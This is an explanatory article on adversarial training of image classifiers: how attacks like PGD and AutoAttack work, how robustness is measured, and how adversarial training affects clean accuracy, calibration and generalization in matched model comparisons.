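# Side effects of adversarial training on calibration, interpretability and generalization at fixed model size

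## What is adversarial training?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered its input to fool it. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. During training, an attack algorithm searches for small changes to each image that would make the model fail, and the model then learns from the changed images. The resulting model resists such attacks far better than a standard model, which is trained only on unaltered images. The method also has unintended effects, including changes in the model's accuracy on unaltered images and in the confidence it assigns to its answers.

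### Adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers that record how bright each colour is at each pixel. A neural network converts this list into one score per class, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is called its confidence.

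Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, classified correctly, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007. That is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and a person can't see the change. The network's answer went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

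The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that random noise has to be very strong before it fools most networks. An attacker succeeds with a much weaker change by computing it from the network itself, which reveals a direction in which a small change is enough to cause a wrong answer.

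### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest alteration that the attacker may make to an image, and a norm is the rule for measuring the alteration's size. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little.

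Most of the experiments use three sets of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, including 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes of 600 each. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on it.

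*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robust classifiers, adopted the budgets that are now customary. These are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. The fractions are over 255 because computers store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows a shift of up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

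The two CIFAR budgets allow different perturbations, so a model trained under one norm has not been trained against everything the other allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half the full range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

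Budgets have to be small enough that the correct label does not change. With an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5, an attacker could turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. Even with sensible budgets, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms cover only a narrow range of the changes that might cause errors, because a small rotation or colour shift can exceed the budget while the picture still looks much the same. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes measured by these norms necessary but not sufficient.

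### The objective, and how training pursues it

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to minimize the average of a quantity called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is one and grows as the probability falls.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the objective that adversarial training has followed since. Write θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and L for the loss:

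minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the model's loss under the most harmful permitted alteration, which the attacker tries to find. The outer minimum means that the trainer chooses weights to keep this worst-case loss low. If the maximum loss on an image is small enough, no alteration within the budget can fool the model on that image.

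For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient, which gives for each value in the image the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
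4. Clip the result. Wherever a value has moved further than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range of brightness.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then update the weights on the altered image with the correct label of the original.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues computed each attack in seven steps of size 2, with a maximum change of 8 to any pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. Each weight update therefore requires seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The attack is computed anew for each batch, using the updated weights.

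For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and answer A when s is positive and B when s is negative. The input (0.60, 0.30) belongs to class A, and the classifier labels it correctly because s = 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. For simplicity, the attack starts at the input itself, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.08. The loss rises when s falls, so the attack lowers x₁, which has a positive weight, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. The first step leads to (0.52, 0.38), where s = 1.04 − 1.14 = −0.10, so the classifier already answers B. A second step would lead to (0.44, 0.46), but this changes each value by 0.16, more than the budget allows. Clipping brings the values back to (0.50, 0.40), where s = −0.20, the lowest score within the budget.

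The trainer then updates the weights on (0.50, 0.40) with the label A. Suppose the model turns its score into a probability for A with the logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At the attacked point, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.55. With a learning rate (the multiplier on each update) of 1, the update adds 0.55 times the input to the weights, which go from (2, −3) to about (2.275, −2.780). The attacked point now has a score of about 0.025, which is slightly positive, so the model labels it A. It is still the worst point within the budget, so no permitted change to this input can make the updated model misclassify it.

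In the example, using the whole budget moves the original score by 0.10 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this shift grows with the number of inputs. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a budget of ε can move the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that is about 96m, although no single value changes by more than about 3% of its range. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up in the same way.

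For a linear classifier, the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so one full-size step finds the allowed point with the highest loss. In a deep network the gradient varies from place to place, so PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method, weighting altered and clean images equally in the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, a network trained only on one-step examples overfits to them and has no robustness to PGD.

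PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point, and the evidence for it is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse points. They also cite Danskin's theorem, which implies that the weight update at the worst point lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. Later variants such as TRADES keep the inner search but change the loss. TRADES adds a separate penalty for answers that change within the perturbation budget.

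### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack on each test image and measure the share that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might make the model misclassify more images, so this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

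Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The same model had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

Larger errors in measured robustness arise when a defence makes the gradient uninformative without moving the inputs the model misclassifies any further away. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find those inputs, and the model appears robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect.

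The spoiling can be accidental. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives its answer a probability very close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its answers. On one CIFAR-10 model with such extreme scores, robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved form of PGD that used the cross-entropy, and 40.22% after three other attacks were added.

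Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for the model under test. Two are forms of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

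Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Adversarially trained models held up much better. For example, a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

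RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and distributes many of them for others to study. It excludes designs that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as classifiers whose answers vary at random. RobustBench and AutoAttack are still the usual way to measure robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the reference benchmark, and *VanillaBench* (2026) drew its 186 robust models from RobustBench.

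Once some models had proved robust under such tests, researchers could compare them with standard models in other respects. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that robust models had lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. It also reported that people could recognise features of the object in the robust models' input gradients, while those of standard models looked more like noise. Croce and colleagues used the RobustBench collection to study changes in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and behaviour under distribution shift, when the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

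## What can a comparison at fixed model size show about cause and effect?

A public collection such as RobustBench makes it easy to score many models on two measures, say robust accuracy and calibration, and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. Even if they do, robustness may not be the cause of the better calibration, because the models also differ in size, design, training data and age, and any of these could raise both scores. Comparing models of the same architecture and size removes some of these explanations, but not all of them.

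### Why correlations across many models mislead

Large models trained on a lot of data tend to do better than small ones at most tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this general ability accounts for scores on AI safety tests. For language models, they combined the results of twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then compared how models ranked by that score with how they ranked on each safety test, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. For example, the correlation was 0.82 for a test of everyday ethical knowledge.

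For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score. This score correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers. A model that scores higher on ImageNet-A is therefore nearly always just a better classifier.

The choice of measure can create such a correlation. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the outcomes, where the correct class counts as one and every other class as zero. Across 44 standard ImageNet models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.985 with accuracy. The root-mean-square calibration error, which only compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.15. Ren and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the Brier score into the squared calibration error and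 the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a better Brier score.

Even the sign of a correlation can depend on which models a study includes. Among 63 adversarially trained ImageNet models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between accuracy and robustness to PGD, so the more accurate models tended to be less robust. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a correlation of +0.44 between accuracy and adversarial robustness across 326 ImageNet models. Only about a dozen of these had undergone adversarial training, so the positive figure mostly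 describes differences among models without it, which have little robustness. Model size probably accounts for some of the positive correlation. Across the same 326 models, the number of parameters (a model's weights) correlated positively with accuracy (0.31), adversarial robustness (0.18), robustness to corrupted images (0.44) and several other desirable properties.

A correlation near zero across a whole collection of models can also hide opposite correlations within groups of them. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found practically no correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to image corruptions such as JPEG compression. But when they separated the models by type, the correlation was negative for convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over the whole image, and positive for Transformers, which weigh the parts of an image against one another.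 The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet set, not in those trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

### What a matched pair removes

In a matched pair, a standard model and an adversarially trained model have the same architecture and number of parameters, so neither architecture nor size can explain a difference between them. Averaging the differences over several pairs estimates the effect of adversarial training, and their spread shows whether the effect depends on the architecture.

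Accuracy and robustness can rise together across models trained in the same way, even when adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy in each network. Four of Hesse and colleagues' models show this pattern. After ordinary training, ResNet-50, an older network with 26 million parameters, has an accuracy of 0.76 and an adversarial robustness score of 0.03. ConvNeXt-L, a newer network with 198 million parameters, scores 0.84 and 0.12. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 scores 0.64 and 0.36, and one version of ConvNeXt-L scores 0.78 and 0.59. The larger network scores higher on both measures under either kind of training, but adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points for ResNet-50 and six for ConvNeXt-L.

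Ren and colleagues discuss holding the model constant as a safeguard but have little faith in it, because later work tends to drop such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer measures that separate safety from capability by design. They are worried about what a whole field ends up rewarding, but holding the model constant is still the obvious place to start when studying what one training method does to a model.

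### Eleven pairs on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues collected publicly available models and scored them on nine properties, including the number of parameters. For adversarial training they could form 11 pairs, averaging 86 million parameters: two of older convolutional networks, six from the newer ConvNeXt family and three of Transformers.

The adversarial robustness score uses the one-step attack and ten-step PGD, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Corruption robustness covers images degraded by, for example, compression or changes in contrast. Out-of-domain robustness covers five sets of pictures in unfamiliar styles, including sketches and silhouettes. All three robustness scores are accuracies on the altered or unfamiliar images divided by the model's clean accuracy. Class balance is higher when accuracy and confidence vary less between classes, and object focus is higher when a model loses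 less accuracy after the background is replaced. Shape bias is measured on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | *** |
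| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 | *** |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | none |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 | 0.63 | none |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | * |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | ** |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 | none |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | *** |

The significance marks are more lenient than usual. Three asterisks mean p < 0.05, two mean p < 0.1 and one means p < 0.2, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. At the standard threshold of 0.05, only the changes in accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias are significant. Hesse and colleagues list out-of-domain robustness among the properties that adversarial training improves, even though that gain has no asterisk.

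The scores of the individual models show more clearly how firm each result is. Accuracy falls in all 11 pairs. Out-of-domain robustness rises in six pairs, falls in four and stays the same in one, which is about what chance would produce. Corruption robustness has no mark either, but it falls in ten of the 11 pairs. If adversarial training had no effect on it, rises and falls would be equally likely, and 11 independent pairs would split ten to one or more unevenly only about 1% of the time. These pairs are not fully independent, because two of the standard models serve in two pairs each and only three research groups trained the robust models. Even so, a small but real fall in corruption robustness seems more likely than one would conclude from the missing mark.

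The effect on calibration is harder to judge. Hesse and colleagues' calibration error combines two measures of the gap between confidence and accuracy. One of them averages over all 1,000 classes, most of which receive probabilities near zero, so the values are very small. With adversarial training, the error rises in eight pairs and falls in three. For the Transformer Swin-B it rises from 0.0030 to 0.0083, while for ConvNeXt-B it falls from 0.0089 to 0.0075 or 0.0069, depending on who did the adversarial training. The result therefore depends heavily on which pairs are compared. When Hesse and colleagues re-ran an earlier calibration study on models like those it had used, the adversarially trained models were better calibrated.

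### The measure can decide the sign

Dividing by clean accuracy is meant to show what share of its normal performance a model keeps when the images change, but a model can also raise this score by doing worse on ordinary images. Multiplying the out-of-domain score by clean accuracy gives the accuracy on unfamiliar images. This is 0.82 × 0.60, or about 0.49, for the standard models and 0.74 × 0.63, or about 0.47, for the adversarially trained models. These figures are approximate because they multiply averages; multiplying within each pair before averaging gives 0.50 and 0.47. Adversarial training thus raises out-of-domain robustness as Hesse and colleagues define it, but slightly lowers the share of unfamiliar images that the models get right.

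For ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt in the comparison, the out-of-domain score rises from 0.60 to 0.61 with adversarial training. But that score is measured relative to clean accuracy, which drops from 0.83 to 0.73, so accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures drops from about 0.50 to 0.45. On corrupted images, the relative score falls from 0.65 to 0.60, and accuracy falls further, from about 0.54 to 0.44.

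Plain accuracy and the relative score are both valid measures. Someone choosing a model for unfamiliar pictures needs the plain accuracy, which is how often the model will be right. The relative score is more useful for measuring how much a change of style hurts a model that could do the task before. A claim that adversarial training "helps generalization" means little unless it is clear which measure it refers to.

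The Brier score causes a similar problem within a matched pair. Ren and colleagues accept it for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where it may isolate calibration. That works for temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one fitted number and so doesn't change its answers or its accuracy. But adversarial training changes accuracy. Suppose both models in a pair were perfectly calibrated and gave every answer the same confidence, 0.82 for the standard model and 0.74 for the adversarially trained one. The term p(1 − p) would be about 0.15 for the standard model and 0.19 for the other, and this difference in Brier score would be mistaken for a difference in calibration.

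The measured effect on robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard models with versions trained by a recipe called A1, which combines data augmentation, newer optimisation methods and 600 passes over the data, but uses no adversarial examples. The adversarial robustness score, which is based on simpler attacks, rose from 0.12 to 0.47, almost as much as with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, A1 raised the score only from 0.03 to 0.05, while adversarial training raised it from 0.04 to 0.68 across 11 pairs of models. The two test protocols differ, so the levels of their scores are not comparable. Anyone who used only the simpler attacks would have wrongly concluded that A1 made the models robust, and would then have looked for side effects of that robustness.

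### What pairing leaves open

Models with the same architecture and size can still differ in their training data. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) paired 71 robust models from RobustBench with standard models of the same architectures. They trained all the standard models without external data, but some of the robust models had used it. In those pairs, a difference in confidence could come from the adversarial examples, the extra images or both. Data alone can have a sizeable effect. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 Transformers trained on the standard ImageNet set with counterparts trained on the larger version. With the additional data, out-of-domain robustness rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and calibration error fell from 0.0046 to 0.0027. Both changes are larger than the average change from adversarial training.

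The rest of the training recipe can differ too, including the data augmentation, optimiser and learning rate. In the A1 comparison, corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06 and out-of-domain robustness from 0.52 to 0.31. Hesse and colleagues attribute both drops to overfitting to the training images. If one model in a matched pair used a modern recipe and the other an old one, the difference in recipe could easily outweigh any effect of the adversarial examples.

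Adversarial training needs several times as much computation as ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data, because of its attack steps. A standard model trained for comparison can therefore match the number of passes or the amount of computation, but not both. The two models may also be saved at different points in training if one is chosen for robust accuracy and the other for clean accuracy, and confidence in particular can keep changing late in training. Even two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models if their random starting weights differ, so comparing a single pair of models can't distinguish a small effect from chance.

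Accuracy needs separate treatment because adversarial training changes it. The difference between the two models in a pair is the total effect of adversarial training, including any part due to lower accuracy. To look for effects beyond that part, a researcher might compare models of equal accuracy instead. This answers a different question, and the answer can have the opposite sign. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L has an accuracy of 0.78 and a corruption robustness of 0.65. Its standard twin has a corruption robustness of 0.72, so the total effect is a loss. ResNet-152, an older standard network, also has an accuracy of 0.78 but a corruption robustness of only 0.57, so at equal accuracy adversarial training appears to improve corruption robustness.

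Comparing models at equal accuracy also has a weakness. A standard model that reaches an accuracy of only 0.78 must have some limitation, such as a smaller size, an older design or a shorter training run, and that limitation may directly affect corruption robustness. ResNet-152, for example, has fewer than a third of ConvNeXt-L's parameters. Matching on accuracy therefore reintroduces the differences that the matched pair was supposed to remove. Adjusting statistically for accuracy has the same problem. Dividing by clean accuracy is a crude form of this adjustment, which assumes that accuracy on altered images would otherwise fall in proportion to accuracy on clean ones. Someone deciding whether to use adversarial training needs the total effect. The effect at equal accuracy helps explain the mechanism, but estimating it requires more assumptions.

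Finally, the models in a pair differ in training procedure, and robustness is only one result of that procedure. Adversarial training also exposes the model to altered images, makes the training task harder and changes how closely the model fits its data. Any of these might produce a side effect without robustness playing a part. For example, two adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-L, from different research groups, have the same adversarial robustness score, 0.59, and nearly the same clean accuracy, 0.78 and 0.77. Yet they behave differently on unfamiliar pictures, with out-of-domain scores of 0.86 and 0.49, compared with 0.67 for the standard model. The out-of-domain score is a geometric mean over five sets of pictures, so near-failure on a single set could account for much of the gap.

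### Three stronger tests

Varying the perturbation budget, ε, can give stronger evidence about cause. A researcher trains the same architecture several times with ε set to 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and keeps the data, the recipe and the number of updates fixed. The model with ε = 0 is a standard model trained with the same recipe as the others, which removes most doubts about whether the models differ in other ways. If a side effect grows steadily with ε, the adversarial examples very probably cause it. If it grows at first and then shrinks, a comparison of one standard and one adversarially trained model will find a benefit or a harm depending on the budget chosen. Several runs at each budget would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

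However, clean accuracy is likely to fall as ε rises, so a steady trend can't separate an effect of robustness from an effect of lost accuracy. Another series of models, trained on random changes of the same sizes, would help show whether a side effect comes from training on altered images in general. These models should gain much less robustness, because the changes aren't chosen to hurt them most. A side effect that appears equally in both series therefore probably comes from the altered images rather than from robustness.

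Another test is to produce the side effect by other means. If one ingredient of adversarial training, such as a longer run, produces the whole side effect without making the model robust, robustness is not needed to explain it. Similarly, temperature scaling can correct a model's overconfidence without changing any of its answers, so the same altered images still fool the model. Good calibration therefore does not require robustness, though robustness may still affect calibration, since a property can have more than one cause. A fair comparison should apply temperature scaling to both models in a pair, to see whether adversarial training offers anything beyond this correction, which takes much less computation.

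The side effect may also help to produce the robustness. To test this, a researcher can induce the property directly, for example by training a model to have input gradients that look meaningful to people, and then attack the model. Hesse and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of this kind for shape bias. They include two standard versions of the Transformer ViT-B that are almost equal in size but cut the image into patches of 16 or 32 pixels a side. The version with larger patches has a much higher shape bias (0.62 against 0.40) but a slightly lower adversarial robustness score (0.16 against 0.18). An adversarially trained ViT-B scores 0.77 for shape bias and 0.55 for robustness. In this one case, a large increase in shape bias did not increase robustness, which counts against the idea that relying on shape makes adversarially trained models robust. However, the larger patches also lowered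 accuracy from 0.81 to 0.76, and they may have had other effects that hid a benefit from shape bias. A positive result would need similar caution, because a method that induces the property might also make the model's output change more slowly as the input changes, and that alone could make the model harder to attack.

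## How much accuracy on ordinary inputs does adversarial training cost, and why?

Clean accuracy fell in all 11 of Hesse and colleagues' ImageNet pairs. *VanillaBench* made a much larger comparison, between the clean accuracy of the 186 robust models on RobustBench and published figures for standard models, with architectures matched as closely as possible.

### How large the loss is

| Images and budget | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean gap, all matches (points) | Mean gap, exact matches only (points) |
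|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

On CIFAR-10, the robust models get about 12.5% of the test images wrong, roughly two and a half times the 5% or so that standard models of similar design get wrong. The gap is 7.6 points. Among the 90 exactly matched pairs, only one robust model is more accurate than its standard counterpart, by 0.39 points on ImageNet.

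*VanillaBench* compared 94 models with a standard model of a related architecture, because nobody had published the accuracy of a standard model with exactly the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, some of these substitute baselines look wrong. The most robust model there, a WideResNet-70-16 (a very large convolutional network), has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which *VanillaBench* lists as 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the figure used for the same substitute on CIFAR-10, an easier task. A slightly different standard network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 accuracies seem to have been used in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake, inflating the gap. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is therefore the safer estimate, although it rests on ten models.

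Other weaknesses probably make the loss look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were trained on additional images, which clearly helps both clean and robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues note. The baselines also come from papers and model libraries rather than new training runs, so the recipes differ within each pair. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* deliberately used library models trained with an older recipe even when a newer one was available.

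A comparison within one laboratory avoids most of these problems. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples. The standard model classified 95.29% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 85.49% for the model trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The adversarially trained model's accuracy was nearly ten percentage points lower, and it made about three times as many errors.

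The loss also grows with the perturbation budget. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, trained ResNet-50 networks, apparently on CIFAR-10, with three ℓ2 budgets:

| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy on training images (%) | Clean accuracy on test images (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.98 | 95.25 | 4.73 |
| 0.25 | 97.23 | 92.77 | 4.46 |
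| 1.0 | 86.03 | 81.62 | 4.41 |

Accuracy on the training images falls by almost exactly as much as accuracy on the test images. The robust models therefore fit the training images less well, but generalize from them about as well as before. The series gives only one figure per budget, but a drop of 14 points is far too large to be chance, and any explanation of the lost accuracy has to account for this poorer fit.

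### A task where no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple task they invented. Each input belongs to class A or class B and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, but has the wrong sign in 5% of cases. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class A and equally far below zero for class B.

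Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Each feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. For high clean accuracy, a classifier should rely on this average and ignore the strong feature.

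Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice the weak features' mean. For an input of class A, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of class B, and their average has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The same attack lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

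No way of combining the features avoids this conflict. Consider inputs whose strong feature points to A while their weak features look like B. Without an attack, they come from the 5% of class B whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, they also come from the 95% of class A whose strong feature is right, because the attacker can make the two groups look identical by changing only the weak features. A classifier cannot distinguish the groups, so the more often it answers A for these inputs, the more class A inputs it gets right under attack and the more class B inputs it gets wrong on clean data.

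A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford mistakes on only 1% of inputs. Since the ambiguous inputs make up 5% of class B, it can answer A for at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it then gets at most a fifth of the corresponding 95% of class A right, which is 19%. Answering A when the strong feature points to B as well would not help, because such inputs are common in clean data and rare under attack. The same reasoning applies with the classes swapped. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is δ, then

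robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 95% clean accuracy can have at most 95%.

More data or a larger model would not change this, because the bound holds for every possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also proved, for a class of linear models and with the weak features made slightly stronger, that ordinary training produces more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces 95% for both. In this task, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the model ignores features that an attacker can reverse.

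It is unclear whether photographs resemble the task, but Tsipras and colleagues found some likeness in MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while a robust one ignored them. When they trained a standard classifier only on the better-correlated pixels, it became robust without any adversarial examples. Adding weaker pixels back raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. The experiment reproduces the mechanism on real data, though a linear classifier on digits is very different from a deep network on photographs.

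### Splitting the error in two

An attacked model can fail on an image for either of two reasons. It may get the original image wrong, or it may get the original right but lie so close to changing its answer that a permitted alteration is enough. Zhang and colleagues call the share of images in the former group the natural error and the share in the latter group the boundary error, because such images lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. The groups don't overlap, so

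robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Their training method, TRADES, treats the two parts separately. Its loss has one term for wrong answers on clean images, and its penalty for answers that change within the budget applies whatever the correct label is. A weight, written 1/λ, sets how much the penalty counts. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked them with twenty-step PGD. The error columns below follow from their accuracies:

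| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 8.69 | 64.78 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 18.28 | 31.08 |

As the weight rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and increased robust accuracy by only 6.0. The tradeoff depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, increasing the weight over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

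Training on altered images does not in itself reduce clean accuracy much. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that penalises changes in the output under random noise instead of searching for the worst alteration. It had 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the standard model's 95.29%, but its robust accuracy was 0.15%. Both the accuracy loss and the robustness seem to come with the search for harmful alterations.

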